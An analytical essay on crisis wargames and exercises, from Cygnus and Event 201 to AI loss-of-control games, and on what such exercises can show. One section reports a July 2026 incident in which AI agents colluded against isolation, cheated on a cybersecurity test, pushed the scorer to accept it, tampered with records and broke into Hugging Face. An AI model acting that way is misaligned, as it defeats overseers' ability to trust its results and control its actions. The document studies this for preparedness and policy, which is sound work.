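Follow-up to the exercises varied. The US government ordered enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population a few months after Dark Winter, but by then the country had also experienced the 11 September attacks and the anthrax letters. The exercise may have helped by giving officials a list of shortages. Crimson Contagion had less time to influence policy. Officials finished a draft report in October 2019 and kept it from the public, and the first known American case of COVID-19 came three months later. *The New York Times* published the draft in March 2020, when hospitals were already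 short of masks. Three months was probably too little time to build a stockpile, but it was enough to decide who would be in charge.

Event 201 took place about two months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cluster of cases. Conspiracy theorists soon claimed that the organisers, who included the Gates Foundation and the World Economic Forum, had planned the pandemic or known that it was coming. In January 2020 the Johns Hopkins team had to explain publicly that the exercise was not a prediction. The scenario resembled the real pandemic because coronaviruses were an obvious choice, having already caused two dangerous outbreaks, SARS and MERS.

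With enough exercises, a close match is also likely to turn up by chance. Suppose that each exercise has a one-in-ten chance of closely resembling the next pandemic. Among 13 independent exercises, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.75.

People then remember the exercise that matched a real event. The organisers of Event 201 streamed it online and published their materials, but rumours about it spread anyway. A group that publishes a scenario about an escaped AI shortly before a real incident should expect similar accusations.

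### What Britain did with Exercise Cygnus

The fullest record of what happens after an exercise comes from Britain. More than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus over three days in October 2016, including officials from 13 government departments, the health service and six prisons. They rehearsed the response to an influenza pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 deaths. The organisers concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient" for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) traces what happened to those lessons.

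In February 2017, a ministerial committee led by Prime Minister Theresa May discussed pandemic influenza. The main conclusion of Cygnus does not appear in the minutes. The committee did ask for work on keeping non-essential workers at home, a wider range of scenarios, and more radical ways to slow transmission. Officials then set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board but left all three subjects out of its work plan.

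The committee never met again. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while many of its staff prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. Several of these concerned social care. Cygnus had shown how much support care homes would need if hospitals moved patients into them, as hospitals did in the spring of 2020.

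Brexit does not fully excuse the delays, because the work was already short of resources in August 2017 and a year behind schedule by April 2018. Ministers also pointed out that the no-deal preparations had left them with about 15,000 extra staff and a better understanding of medical supply chains. The main problem was that nobody with authority had to account for unfinished work. Busy ministers could stop worrying because having a board and a timetable looked like progress.

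Implementing all 22 lessons would still have left large gaps, because Cygnus began in the seventh week of the pandemic, too late for anyone to practise stopping the virus early. Players in RAND's *Robot Insurgency* likewise could not practise containing the AI agents early.

Britain held exercises for coronaviruses as well as influenza, so the common criticism that it prepared for the wrong virus is only partly true. Of the 13 entries in the Inquiry's timeline of key exercises between 2003 and 2018, six concerned pandemic influenza and five concerned SARS or MERS, which are both coronavirus diseases. The influenza exercises covered enormous outbreaks that officials did not try to stop, while the coronavirus exercises covered small ones that they expected to contain. No exercise combined a new disease with pandemic-scale spread, so officials never practised mass testing, mass contact tracing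 or lockdowns. The Inquiry found that nobody at the health department or its public health agency had compared the two kinds of exercise and asked how Britain might slow a large outbreak of a new disease.

AI exercises have a similar gap. Some deal with cyberattacks by criminals or states who control their AI, and others with AI systems that nobody controls and that are often vastly capable from the start. The missing case is an AI of ordinary ability that escapes control and spreads widely.

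Secrecy also kept the lessons from organisations that could have used them. The body that represents English local councils obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another organisation went to court. It did not hear of Exercise Alice, held in 2016 and about MERS, until autumn 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed local plans. Care home companies and the Royal College of Nursing could not learn from Cygnus either, although the exercise had identified social care as a weak point.

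The Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. Each exercise would cover the first outbreak and several waves over a number of years, and outside experts would challenge the plans. In autumn 2025 the UK government completed the first three phases of Exercise Pegasus, with thousands of participants. A minister told the House of Lords that a fourth phase, on recovery, was scheduled for summer 2026 and that the government would publish a report in winter 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government used early findings in its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaced the 2011 influenza strategy. Pegasus again used a single disease, though the Department of Health and Social Care (2025) expects the lessons to apply to others.

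### An opponent without a history

Past outbreaks gave British planners numbers to work with. Their 2011 strategy assumed that half the population would fall ill and that, without effective treatment, 2.5 per cent of those people would die. For a population of 67 million, this means

67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.

The estimate could be badly wrong, but anyone can see where it came from and correct it when new data arrive. To make a similar estimate for an uncontrolled AI, a planner would need to know how many computers it could reach, how quickly it could spread and how much harm it would choose to do. No past case supplies these numbers, and the last depends on the AI's aims.

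Nuclear planners knew what their weapons could do. They also faced human opponents who had cities to protect and could be reached by hotline, and American players could imagine themselves in a Soviet general's position. Even so, the experts in Proud Prophet disagreed about how the Soviet Union would respond, and the officials in the Berlin games may have assumed that Soviet leaders shared their caution. Designers of AI exercises should expect to make larger mistakes in predicting their opponent's behavior, because they cannot assume that an AI fears destruction, keeps promises or understands a warning as a person would.

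The old games therefore offer little guidance on whether a crisis with an AI would escalate, or whether the AI would bargain. They are more useful for showing how governments act on an exercise's findings, because the failures after Cygnus had little to do with influenza. Staff moved to more urgent work, a committee stopped meeting and people who needed the report never saw it. The same could happen just as easily after an AI exercise, and the delay might do more harm. Influenza had changed little three and a half years after Cygnus, but a plan for containing the AI systems of 2026 may be of little use against those of 2029.

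The case for publishing results is also more complicated than it was for Cygnus, because a capable AI, unlike a virus, could read an after-action report, as could people who want to misuse AI. Nuclear planners had the same problem with Soviet spies. One compromise would be to publish the weaknesses in coordination, staffing and supplies but restrict technical details, such as how a government would find and isolate an escaped model.

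The Inquiry also recommended that governments focus less on the cause of an emergency and more on its impact and what they can do about it. For AI, where the cause is the hardest part to predict, an exercise could start with an emergency procedure, such as running hospitals without their usual computer systems, instead of a scenario about how the emergency began. Officials might test the procedure against a criminal attack, a faulty update and an AI that nobody controls. If it failed in all three cases, they would know what to repair without having to decide which was most likely.

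## What can an exercise prove about the future?

The Vietnam games of 1964 suggested correctly that bombing would fail, while the Berlin games and Proud Prophet gave opposite impressions of how a nuclear crisis would go. Nobody could have told from the endings alone which games to trust. A better guide is the kind of claim that somebody bases on an exercise. Suppose that the players running an AI company learn that a model has copied itself abroad, and wait two days before telling the government. The organisers might draw four conclusions:

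- *A possibility*: sensible people could delay such a report.
- *A gap*: the government's plan sets no deadline for reporting.
- *A tendency*: companies usually delay.
- *A likelihood*: a real AI will probably escape because of a late report.

One session can establish that the human decision is possible, provided that the players had realistic information and motives. It can't establish that a model could do the copying, because the organisers invented that part. The gap is even easier to establish, because the evidence is in the plan. The exercise gave people a reason to read it, and anyone who does can see whether it has a deadline.

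A tendency requires many groups, and players who decide roughly as real managers would. A likelihood requires more still, because it combines three probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 2 per cent chance of copying itself abroad in the next five years, that a company would delay its report 80 per cent of the time, and that a delay would lead to a lasting loss of control half the time. The chance of the whole sequence is

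0.02 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.008,

or less than 1 per cent. In the exercise, however, the organisers begin with the copy already abroad, so 40 per cent of sessions end in disaster. Anyone who reads that figure as a forecast overstates the danger fifty times. The designers set the first probability to 1 and the facilitator chooses the third, so the players' behaviour is evidence only about the second.

### Surprises and flaws in plans

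Schelling thought that games could produce one kind of insight that solitary analysis could not. *Thomas Schelling* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, quotes his 1987 essay on the subject. He granted that games motivate people and let them try out policies they would not yet propose seriously, but he thought an analyst could in principle reach the same conclusions without a game. Nobody, however imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him", so somebody else has to supply them.

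*How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (Parson, 1996) repeats one of Schelling's examples. During a game about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran, a military planner realised that Tehran had ten times as much usable jet fuel as anyone had thought, because households cooked with kerosene, which aircraft can also burn. Parson adds a 1990 British simulation that tested a plan to create a market inside the National Health Service. The players who bought care were short of money and pressed hospitals to lower its quality, so real buyers and hospitals would need to agree on measures of quality beforehand. Doubts about the realism of either game do not undermine these insights, because people could check how much kerosene there was and whether the reform included measures of quality without relying on the game.

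Schelling's argument shows that people need one another's ideas, but not that they need a game to get them. A colleague who reads the plan might notice the kerosene too. A game does give an opponent a reason to look for weaknesses, and it requires players to say exactly what they would do. His argument also doesn't show that a surprising idea is correct or important. In 1964, Schelling debated the value of crisis games in memos with his RAND colleagues Robert Levine and William Jones. Levine republished the exchange in 1991 because he felt the issues were still relevant, according to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). Parson cites Levine among the critics of such methods, whose complaints include exaggerated claims, arbitrary assumptions, poor documentation and a lack of peer review.

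Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, calls the knowledge that games yield "indicative". At best, a game indicates what might happen and which causes might lead to which effects, and people need judgement to apply what they learn. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, builds on a scale by John Hanley that ranks problems by how much people don't know. An engineer designing a bridge has reliable formulas. A crew hunting a submarine at least knows the odds that it is in a given area. At the far end of the scale, people understand a problem so poorly that they cannot say which factors matter. Rubel puts much of warfare there, and a loss of control over AI surely belongs there too.

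Some findings need less judgement. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally and could not just expect it to arrive. This was a legal requirement, so it still applied after the game ended. By contrast, Rubel warns against using a freely adjudicated game to see "who would win", because the people running it sometimes decide which situation they need for the next move, then work backwards to the results that would produce it.

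The Japanese navy's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway in 1942 shows why these kinds of evidence deserve different treatment. In the game, American bombers sank a Japanese carrier and the umpires brought it back. Historians often cite this as proof of arrogance, and Parson mentions a claim that the navy rigged its games to mislead senior officers. Rubel defends the umpires because the sinking came from a very lucky dice roll for a type of bomber that rarely hit ships. He thinks the serious mistake was the response to a question somebody asked during the game about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was attacking Midway. The planners apparently ignored the question, although it called at least for wider searches. If Rubel is right, they could reasonably dismiss the sinking as weak evidence about the likely result, but not the question, because it exposed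 a gap in the plan.

An assumption built into an exercise can also produce what looks like a result. In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, a small group of experts played the national leadership. The game's directors pressed them to make quick, aggressive decisions, which let the commanders below them strike first and win. In its report, the college praised fast, networked command. Rubel, who watched the game, considers that conclusion invalid because the leadership had behaved unrealistically. An AI exercise in which ministers approve every shutdown within minutes could likewise make fast shutdowns look effective.

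### Why players come away convinced

Players often leave a game with strong beliefs. Perla and McGrady (2011) explain this in *Why Wargaming Works* by describing a game as a "synthetic experience", closer to living through events than to reading about them. A reader of fiction briefly believes the story, then sorts fact from invention. Players also help create the story, take responsibility for their decisions and face the consequences. Perla and McGrady think this experience can prepare leaders even for a crisis that differs from the game in its details.

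Perla and McGrady draw part of their case from psychology. In one experiment, students read either a plain account of how George Washington became the first US president or one that made his election seem uncertain. Those who read the second account took longer to confirm that he had been the first president, although they all knew it. Perla and McGrady concede that this "doesn't prove much". Their examples from practice are mixed. They credit the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s with helping to train the commanders who won the Pacific war, but say that a disaster game in July 2004 did not seem to help the federal emergency agency respond to Hurricane Katrina the following year.

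Perla and McGrady say that games change people "for good or ill", and the mechanism they describe would work equally well for a false lesson. A player who sees an AI outwit all the players may feel certain that resistance is hopeless, even if the facilitator overestimated the AI. Parson warns that vivid exercises encourage too much confidence in small samples. He notes that people overgeneralise from real experiences too, and that an exercise at least lets them replay a problem under different conditions. His main remedy is a long, critical discussion afterwards, in which players ask why something happened and what would have reversed it.

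Players' behaviour, like their beliefs, can mislead analysts. Rubel observes that players tend to be more aggressive than real commanders, because no lives are at stake, no subordinates protest and nothing happens after the last move. In Cold War naval games, American players often lost ships carrying landing forces because they had left them exposed. Yet Schelling's Berlin players were so cautious that the organisers struggled to provoke them. The direction of the error seems to depend on the players and the design, so analysts cannot correct for it just by assuming that real officials would be calmer, or bolder, than the players in an AI exercise.

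### Wargames as experiments

Parson doubted that games would make good experiments, because complex games are hard to repeat under controlled conditions (*Parson*, 2007, a blog post that summarises another of his works). He also doubted that games could teach decision-makers the essence of a complicated problem, since the designers would first have to understand it better than the decision-makers did. He thought games were most useful for producing new ideas, and saw some promise in using them to combine technical knowledge with political and economic knowledge.

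Political scientists have since become more optimistic. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, recommend games for studying rare events and decisions that are hard to observe. They argue mainly from *ecological validity*, the extent to which people behave in a test as they would in real life. Compared with a survey, a wargame can involve players who resemble real decision-makers and make them deal with one another and with the results of their choices. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, accepts that this may make games better than surveys but points out that they could still be too unrealistic to support conclusions about real crises. No game can reproduce the stress of a decision that might kill millions of people.

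Lin-Greenberg and colleagues say that games are better for explaining why something happened than for predicting what will happen. Tecott finds this too modest, because researchers who learn that a certain kind of warning makes leaders more cautious should be able to predict more caution after such warnings. She agrees that a single game cannot support confident predictions, but thinks researchers could learn something about probable effects from a well-designed experiment repeated many times. Her argument is persuasive for human decisions, but to predict a loss of control, researchers would also need to know how the AI would respond to those decisions.

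The idea of changing one condition and playing again is not new. Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, describe a RAND game built so that researchers could alter key variables and rerun it. The *International Crisis Wargame*, which Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021), in *Wargaming as a Methodology*, present as a model, takes this much further. It asks whether hacking a country's nuclear command systems makes nuclear war more likely. Groups of four to six players act as the cabinet of "Our State", which faces an equally powerful rival, "Other State". The researchers randomly assign each group to one of four conditions:

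| | Our State cannot hack the rival's command system | Our State can hack it |
|---|---|---|
| **Our State's own system is secure** | Neither | Attack only |
| **Our State's own system is vulnerable** | Vulnerability only | Both |

Everything else stays the same. A facilitator reads from a script and may not add information. The group responds to the rival's seizure of a disputed region, then to a full invasion, and records each decision on a standard form. A session takes about three hours. By 2021 more than 500 people had played, in over 100 runs.

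To make the runs comparable, Schechter and colleagues gave up much of what Schelling valued. Nobody plays the rival, so no opponent can do anything unexpected, and the players' response to the first crisis does not affect the second. The design suits the study of immediate decisions, but not of how a crisis escalates over several rounds.

Researchers could study a suspected AI attack in the same way, by telling half the groups that an AI was responsible and leaving the others uncertain. Suppose 30 of the 50 groups in the first condition recommended calling Beijing, compared with 20 of the 50 in the second. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, only about one time in twenty. With two groups in each condition, as in an experiment the size of RAND's *Robot Insurgency* series, even the most extreme result, in which both groups in the first condition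 recommended the call and neither in the second did, would be weak evidence of an effect. If two of the four groups would have recommended the call whatever they were told, random assignment would produce that result one time in six.

### Can role-play predict real decisions?

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, two specialists in forecasting, tested whether role-play could forecast the outcomes of real conflicts. They disguised conflicts whose outcomes they knew and wrote a short description of each, with a list of possible decisions. Some participants read the description and chose the decision they thought most likely. Others played the opposing parties and negotiated, and the researchers treated the resulting decision as a forecast. The conflicts included artists occupying a museum, nurses demanding higher pay, a hostile takeover and a dispute between countries over water.

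Green published the first comparison in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002). He and Armstrong followed it with *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2007) and *Role Thinking* (2011). The figures are the percentages of correct forecasts:

| Method | 2002, six conflicts | 2007, eight conflicts | 2011, nine conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | – | 28 | 28 |
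| Novices' judgement | 28 | 29 | – |
| Experts' judgement | 37 (game theorists) | 32 | – |
| Imagining oneself in each party's position | – | – | 33 (novices), 31 (experts) |
| Acting out the conflict in groups | 64 | – | 60 |

Experts did little better than chance, and so did people who tried to imagine each party's point of view. Students who acted out the conflict were right roughly twice as often. The interaction seems to have helped, perhaps because each side had to respond to offers and refusals that nobody would have imagined alone. These results are the best evidence that role-play can predict what people tend to decide.

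The 2002 study included 158 role-play forecasts, but they concerned only six conflicts, and the later work added just three. Accuracy varied widely between conflicts, so a different selection might have given a different average. The researchers knew the outcomes when they wrote the descriptions, and may have unintentionally included details that pointed to the right answer. They also gave participants a list of possible outcomes that included the actual one. The comparison between methods is uneven because role-players worked in groups, while most of the other forecasters worked alone. Much of the evidence comes from Green and Armstrong, who recommend the method.

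Even with a success rate of 60 per cent, two forecasts in five are wrong. The parties in these conflicts were also all human, with familiar motives such as money, pride and security. The results might therefore apply to a negotiation between a government and an AI company about a shutdown, but they do not support forecasts of what the AI would do, because students have no comparable insight into its motives. Researchers could test whether the results apply to such negotiations by disguising a past dispute between a government and an AI company and seeing whether role-players reach the real outcome.

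### Four runs or forty-three

Most AI exercises have no real outcome to compare with, so analysts look at how often something happens across runs. If an event never occurs in n independent runs, the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with this, at the usual 95 per cent confidence limit, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For four runs, the limit is about 53 per cent. An event that happens in that share of games would still be absent from four in a row about one time in twenty. For 43 runs, the limit falls to about 7 per cent. The same calculation applies in reverse to something that happens every time. All four *Robot Insurgency* groups thought it vital to cooperate with other countries, including China, but this is compatible with a true rate as low as 47 per cent among similar groups.

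In the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, the final deployment was never delayed over immediate safety concerns. Taken at face value, this suggests that such a delay would occur in at most 7 per cent of games. But the formula behind that figure assumes that the games are independent, and these games shared facilitators, rules and a similar kind of player, any of which could have produced the same result every time.

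Statisticians handle a similar problem in surveys, where people from one village tend to answer alike. If ρ measures how strongly the results of m games resemble one another, from 0 for independent games to 1 for identical ones, the games are worth roughly

m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nobody has measured ρ for AI exercises, so these values are only illustrations:

| Similarity between games (ρ) | 43 games are worth about | Upper limit if the event never occurs |
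|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 14 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 48% |

At a similarity (ρ) of 0.2, 43 games provide little more evidence than four independent ones. More games of the same kind would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent games can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 5 here. A few games from designers who use different rules and players and hold different beliefs about AI would add more.

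Rubel gives two reasons for distrusting a count of how often a finding recurs across different games. First, the same people may be repeating the same opinions. This happened when a large military organisation gave more weight to findings that came up more often, while the same senior experts kept attending. Second, similar events can have different causes. He imagines two games in which several ships of one type sink. In one, the sinkings follow from a careful assessment of the ships' defences. In the other, the umpires sink them on purpose to see how commanders handle the reports. It would be a mistake to count both as evidence that the ships are vulnerable. Similarly, the wars between the United States and China in several AI exercises may reflect the players' reasoning in one game and a facilitator's need for drama in another.

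Small numbers do much less harm when the aim is to find gaps. Only one of the four *Robot Insurgency* groups raised the need for secure communications. If each group had a one-in-four chance of noticing this, the chance that at least one of four would do so is

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68.

Four runs are thus fairly likely to reveal a problem that most groups overlook, but they provide almost no information about how often groups overlook it. Rubel recommends combining games this way, taking a flaw in communications from one and a shortage of weapons from another without counting how often each appears. An organiser who has found one gap still cannot conclude that there are no more. With these odds, all four groups would have missed this one about a third of the time.

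### The break-in of July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents offers a rare chance to compare AI exercises with a real event. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart communicated on an unauthorised message board, and METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on their entire cybersecurity test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

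| Feature of the incident | Earlier exercises |
|---|---|
| AI agents attacked computer networks without human orders | RAND's *Robot Insurgency* assumed this |
| The trouble began inside a leading AI company | The Washington simulation of April 2025 and the *AI 2027* exercises began with such a company |
| The agents tried to hide what they had done | The story *AI 2027* includes an AI that conceals sabotage |
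| Outsiders depended on the company for information | This emerged during play in several exercises |
| Agents that were meant to be separate organised themselves | Partly anticipated: some games had groups of AIs, but usually as ready-made factions |
| The agents wanted to do well on a test | Absent from the published accounts of the main exercises |
| The main target was another AI company | Absent from the main exercises, which concentrated on infrastructure, governments and stolen models |

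Credit for the first three matches belongs to the scenario writers, not to the play, because the organisers had settled these features before play began. The July incident, not *Robot Insurgency*, showed that AI agents could attack networks.

The dependence on companies is a better test because players encountered it themselves, and the investigation had the same difficulty. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July, according to the full report, whose opening beSpacific (2026) reposted under the same title. They stated that, apart from omissions they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, still objected to the restrictive terms and wanted a neutral body to have the kind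 of access that American investigators have after a plane crash, by law if companies refuse. The European officials who had to rely on the fictional developer of FlowGPT asked for independent expertise for much the same reason.

The most important thing the exercises missed is the agents' aim. AI players usually have large ambitions, such as survival or power, or have to balance human values against their own. In July, a large group of agents caused a serious security incident over something as minor as the scoring of a test. Players who expect a hostile superintelligence might look for signs of a plan to seize power and pay too little attention to ordinary cheating. The agents also did not all behave alike. Another comment on the LessWrong copy quotes an agent that refused to take part and called another agent's actions malicious. In the *AI 2027* games, AIs fought because their instructions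 differed, but a designer could also include agents that share a task and disagree about how far to go. One of them might then warn the defenders.

The incident did not test the exercises' main findings about governments. OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers, so no cabinet had to choose between confronting China and asking for its help. No one had to shut down machines around the world either, so the incident doesn't show whether RAND's players were right to be pessimistic about doing so.

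Comparisons after an event also make the exercises look more accurate than they were, because whoever makes them chooses which features to compare. As with the pandemic exercises, some details were bound to match by chance. Organisers could make the next comparison fairer by writing down beforehand which features they expect in a real incident, how confident they are in each, and which come from the players rather than the script.

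## Do exercises change participants or policy?

Organisers of AI exercises often care less about predicting a crisis than about changing the people who play. An official might enjoy the afternoon without learning anything, or come away alarmed about AI and do nothing about it at work. It therefore helps to grade the evidence for each kind of effect separately:

| Effect | What would show it | Evidence from exercises on advanced AI |
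|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Players rate the session highly or want to play again | Fair, but without published figures |
| Knowledge | Players answer factual questions better than before, and better than people who only read a briefing | Weak: mainly facilitators' impressions |
| Changed beliefs | Players' judgements shift and stay changed months later | Weak: facilitators' impressions and personal accounts |
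| Changed behaviour | Players do something at work that they would not otherwise have done | Weak: a few examples |
| Changed policy | Officials adopt or alter a plan because of an exercise | Good for one playbook, weak for laws |

### What players take away

By early 2020, Avin and colleagues had the impression that players were satisfied. Most said they would play again, and many wanted to read more about the organisations and strategies in the game. But enjoyment is a poor measure of learning, and people who agree to spend half a day on a role-play about AI are likely to enjoy it.

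Researchers can measure changes in players' knowledge by asking the same questions before and after play. *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) reports a study that did this with 30 adults, who played a party game about generative AI in groups of three, mostly with friends. The researchers graded each player's understanding of how the AI behaves as accurate (1), unclear (0) or flawed (−1). A player who replaces a mistaken belief with a correct one gains two points, and one who picks up a false belief loses points.

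A party game is very different from a cabinet crisis, so the study is not evidence that officials learn from AI exercises. Its scoring method would suit such exercises, though, because it can detect false lessons. For example, organisers could ask players before and after an exercise who has the legal power to close a data centre, and check whether those who were right beforehand are still right afterwards.

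Beliefs about the future are harder to grade because nobody has the answers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players' beliefs can change a lot, which they had not expected. They think players of Intelligence Rising become more willing to accept that AI could transform society, less confident about how far any one government or company can control events, and more aware of how much depends on cybersecurity and computing power. They caution that these are impressions from talking to players during a game and just after it. Adler's account of playing the AI for an afternoon is similar evidence from a player.

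Players' concerns also shifted during a game. In the first turns, especially in games played before ChatGPT's release in 2022, they mostly worried about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms. Later they usually turned to catastrophic risks. Players may have been learning, but the game also introduces more dangerous AI in its later turns, so they could have been responding to the scenario without changing their minds about the real world.

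More rigorous evaluation may settle some of this. In 2024 Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed a study of the players by Lara Mani and colleagues as forthcoming, and said separate research using surveys and interviews was under way. CSER also surveys players before and after sessions, and has promised to publish work that draws on the answers. The results do not appear to be public yet.

A survey before and after play is not enough on its own, because a good briefing might change people's minds just as much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that players' average estimate of the chance of AGI within ten years rises from 30 to 45 per cent, while people who only read a briefing go from 30 to 40 per cent. The game has then added

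(45 − 30) − (40 − 30) = 5 percentage points.

If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, this is a small effect (0.25 standard deviations). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 250 people in each group, which is a lot for this field. *Science 2030* (Brammer, Vora and colleagues), an article by staff of Google DeepMind and designers of Intelligence Rising, puts the game's total number of participants so far at more than 250. The researchers would need even more people if players at the same table influenced one another. They would also have to repeat the survey months later, since a change in belief that fades within a week is unlikely to affect anyone's work.

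The people who run the games may change more than the players do. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising say their concern about an AI race, and especially about a war over AI, has grown significantly. Their game already included sudden crazes for new AI products, but they say the real craze for ChatGPT still caught them emotionally unprepared. They believe the game nevertheless helped them adjust their expectations and redirect their work. If it did, the benefit came after years of facilitating, and a minister who plays once should expect much less.

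### Changes in behaviour and policy

Even a lasting change of belief may not change what somebody does. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded from their games that information and lobbying are not enough to change how companies and governments develop AI, and that incentives have to change too. If they are right, their own game would not be enough either. A company executive might leave a session convinced that racing is dangerous but still face competitors who are racing and investors who want growth.

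The clearest examples of changed behaviour are modest. CISA and the companies learned whom to call. After the US Army's exercise in April 2026, a general's staff began work on a scale for accepting risk from AI agents. The Army's example also shows that an exercise can push policy towards giving AI more freedom.

The best-documented policy effect is CISA's playbook, which the agency planned from the start to write using its two exercises. CISA wanted to find opportunities to share information, examine how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident, and identify weaknesses in existing response plans. It tested a draft of the playbook in the second exercise, which the AI company Scale AI hosted.

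When CISA published the playbook in January 2025, its director, Jen Easterly, said that about 150 specialists in the two exercises had shaped it. The playbook sets out what CISA may do with information that a company shares. An exercise could easily raise this question, because a company would want to know the answer when deciding whether to report an incident. But the announcement gives no example of a change between the draft and the final version, so it is unclear whether the exercises altered the playbook's main ideas or only its details.

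CISA had already decided to write a playbook, so the exercises did not persuade it to do that either. They did bring the playbook's future users together while the text could still change. Whether companies now share more information is the better measure of success. Easterly promised regular updates, which the playbook would need because it dates from 18 months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. CISA has since moved the announcement to its archive, where it keeps material that may no longer reflect current policy.

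Effects on legislation are much harder to trace. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that members of the House of Representatives weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks in the CSIS exercise in July 2026. Within two days of the game, the press was reporting a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models. The timing does not show that the exercise prompted the bill, which *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents as a response to the OpenAI break-in.

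LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes another trigger for a Senate proposal. Senators of both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill in September 2026, and people with knowledge of the talks told the news outlet Semafor that the resignation of a researcher at Anthropic had largely motivated it. LaCasse also describes growing concern in Congress, after the recent cyber incidents, that developers could lose control of their most advanced models.

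Exercises might still have had an indirect influence. A lawmaker who has spent an afternoon on a simulated attack may understand a real one faster, or know which expert to call when drafting a bill. Researchers could check whether the members who played in July were more likely to sponsor AI bills or ask for briefings afterward than similar colleagues who did not play. The members who accepted the invitation were probably already more interested in AI, so the comparison would have to account for what they had done before the game.

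### Why officials might play anyway

Exercises can be worth running for what they teach, even if they don't lead to a law. Brammer and colleagues argue that policy papers and roundtables are often too slow or too vague for a technology that changes as fast as AI. They see value in forecasts and in stories such as *AI 2027*, but point out that neither makes the reader deal with the messiness of human decisions. In an exercise, a player who wants the government to contain an escaped AI "quickly" has to say who will give the order, and may discover that nobody at the table has the authority.

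Playing a rival or an unfamiliar organisation can also correct players' oversimplified ideas about what drives it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think players come to better understand the motives and constraints of companies and foreign governments. This benefit depends on someone in the room knowing how those organisations work. If a group of British civil servants invents the Chinese leadership's reasoning, they may leave more confident in a stereotype.

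Avin and colleagues cite research suggesting that role-play can help political groups avoid *groupthink*, in which people discuss only the options that seem easy or politically safe. An official who would never propose a joint shutdown with China in a real meeting can propose it while playing a role, and the official's colleagues then have to explain what is wrong with it.

Contacts are probably the most practical benefit, but they do not last. Suppose that one in five people in the relevant jobs moves on each year. The chance that an official and a company engineer who met at an exercise are both still in post three years later is

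0.8³ × 0.8³ = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26.

Nearly three-quarters of the pairs would have lost at least one member. This gives agencies a good reason to run short exercises that they can repeat every year, and to record which post to call as well as which person.

### Does a vivid game mislead?

The details that make a game memorable can also distort players' judgement. A detailed story often seems more likely than a vague one, although adding details can never make a story more likely. "An AI escapes from a company and attacks the power grid during a Taiwan crisis" cannot be more probable than "an AI escapes from a company". Players may forget this after spending hours playing through the detailed version.

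CSER says one purpose of Intelligence Rising is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams in governments and companies. By that standard, a game succeeds whenever players become more worried, even if they were already worried enough.

The designers respond that many people start out with too little imagination. Avin and colleagues cite a 1974 study which found that readers tend to reject predictions that differ from their own, even though they would accept the same events as history. They also argue that if AI could transform society within decades, decision-makers need to prepare despite the uncertain timing. They warn players about the game's fast timeline, which has proved more accurate than the designers expected.

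These are reasonable answers, but one good guess about the pace of AI does not show that players leave with sound beliefs about the rest of the game. Organisers could test the effect of vividness by asking players, before and after the game, about two similarly serious dangers, one that the game includes and one that it leaves out. If their estimates rose only for the danger they had acted out, vividness would be a likely cause. If both rose, the game might have taught them something more general, or just frightened them.

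### Steering the players

Organisers can also lead players towards their own opinions, deliberately or not. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators sometimes push the story in a particular direction. Clients have paid for some of the games, which gives the designers an interest in showing that the method works. The choice of subject also affects what players think about, whatever the facilitator does. Google DeepMind wanted to help design a game about AI and science because its staff think science may be AI's most important application. Players of that game will spend their time on different hopes and fears from players of a game about an AI race.

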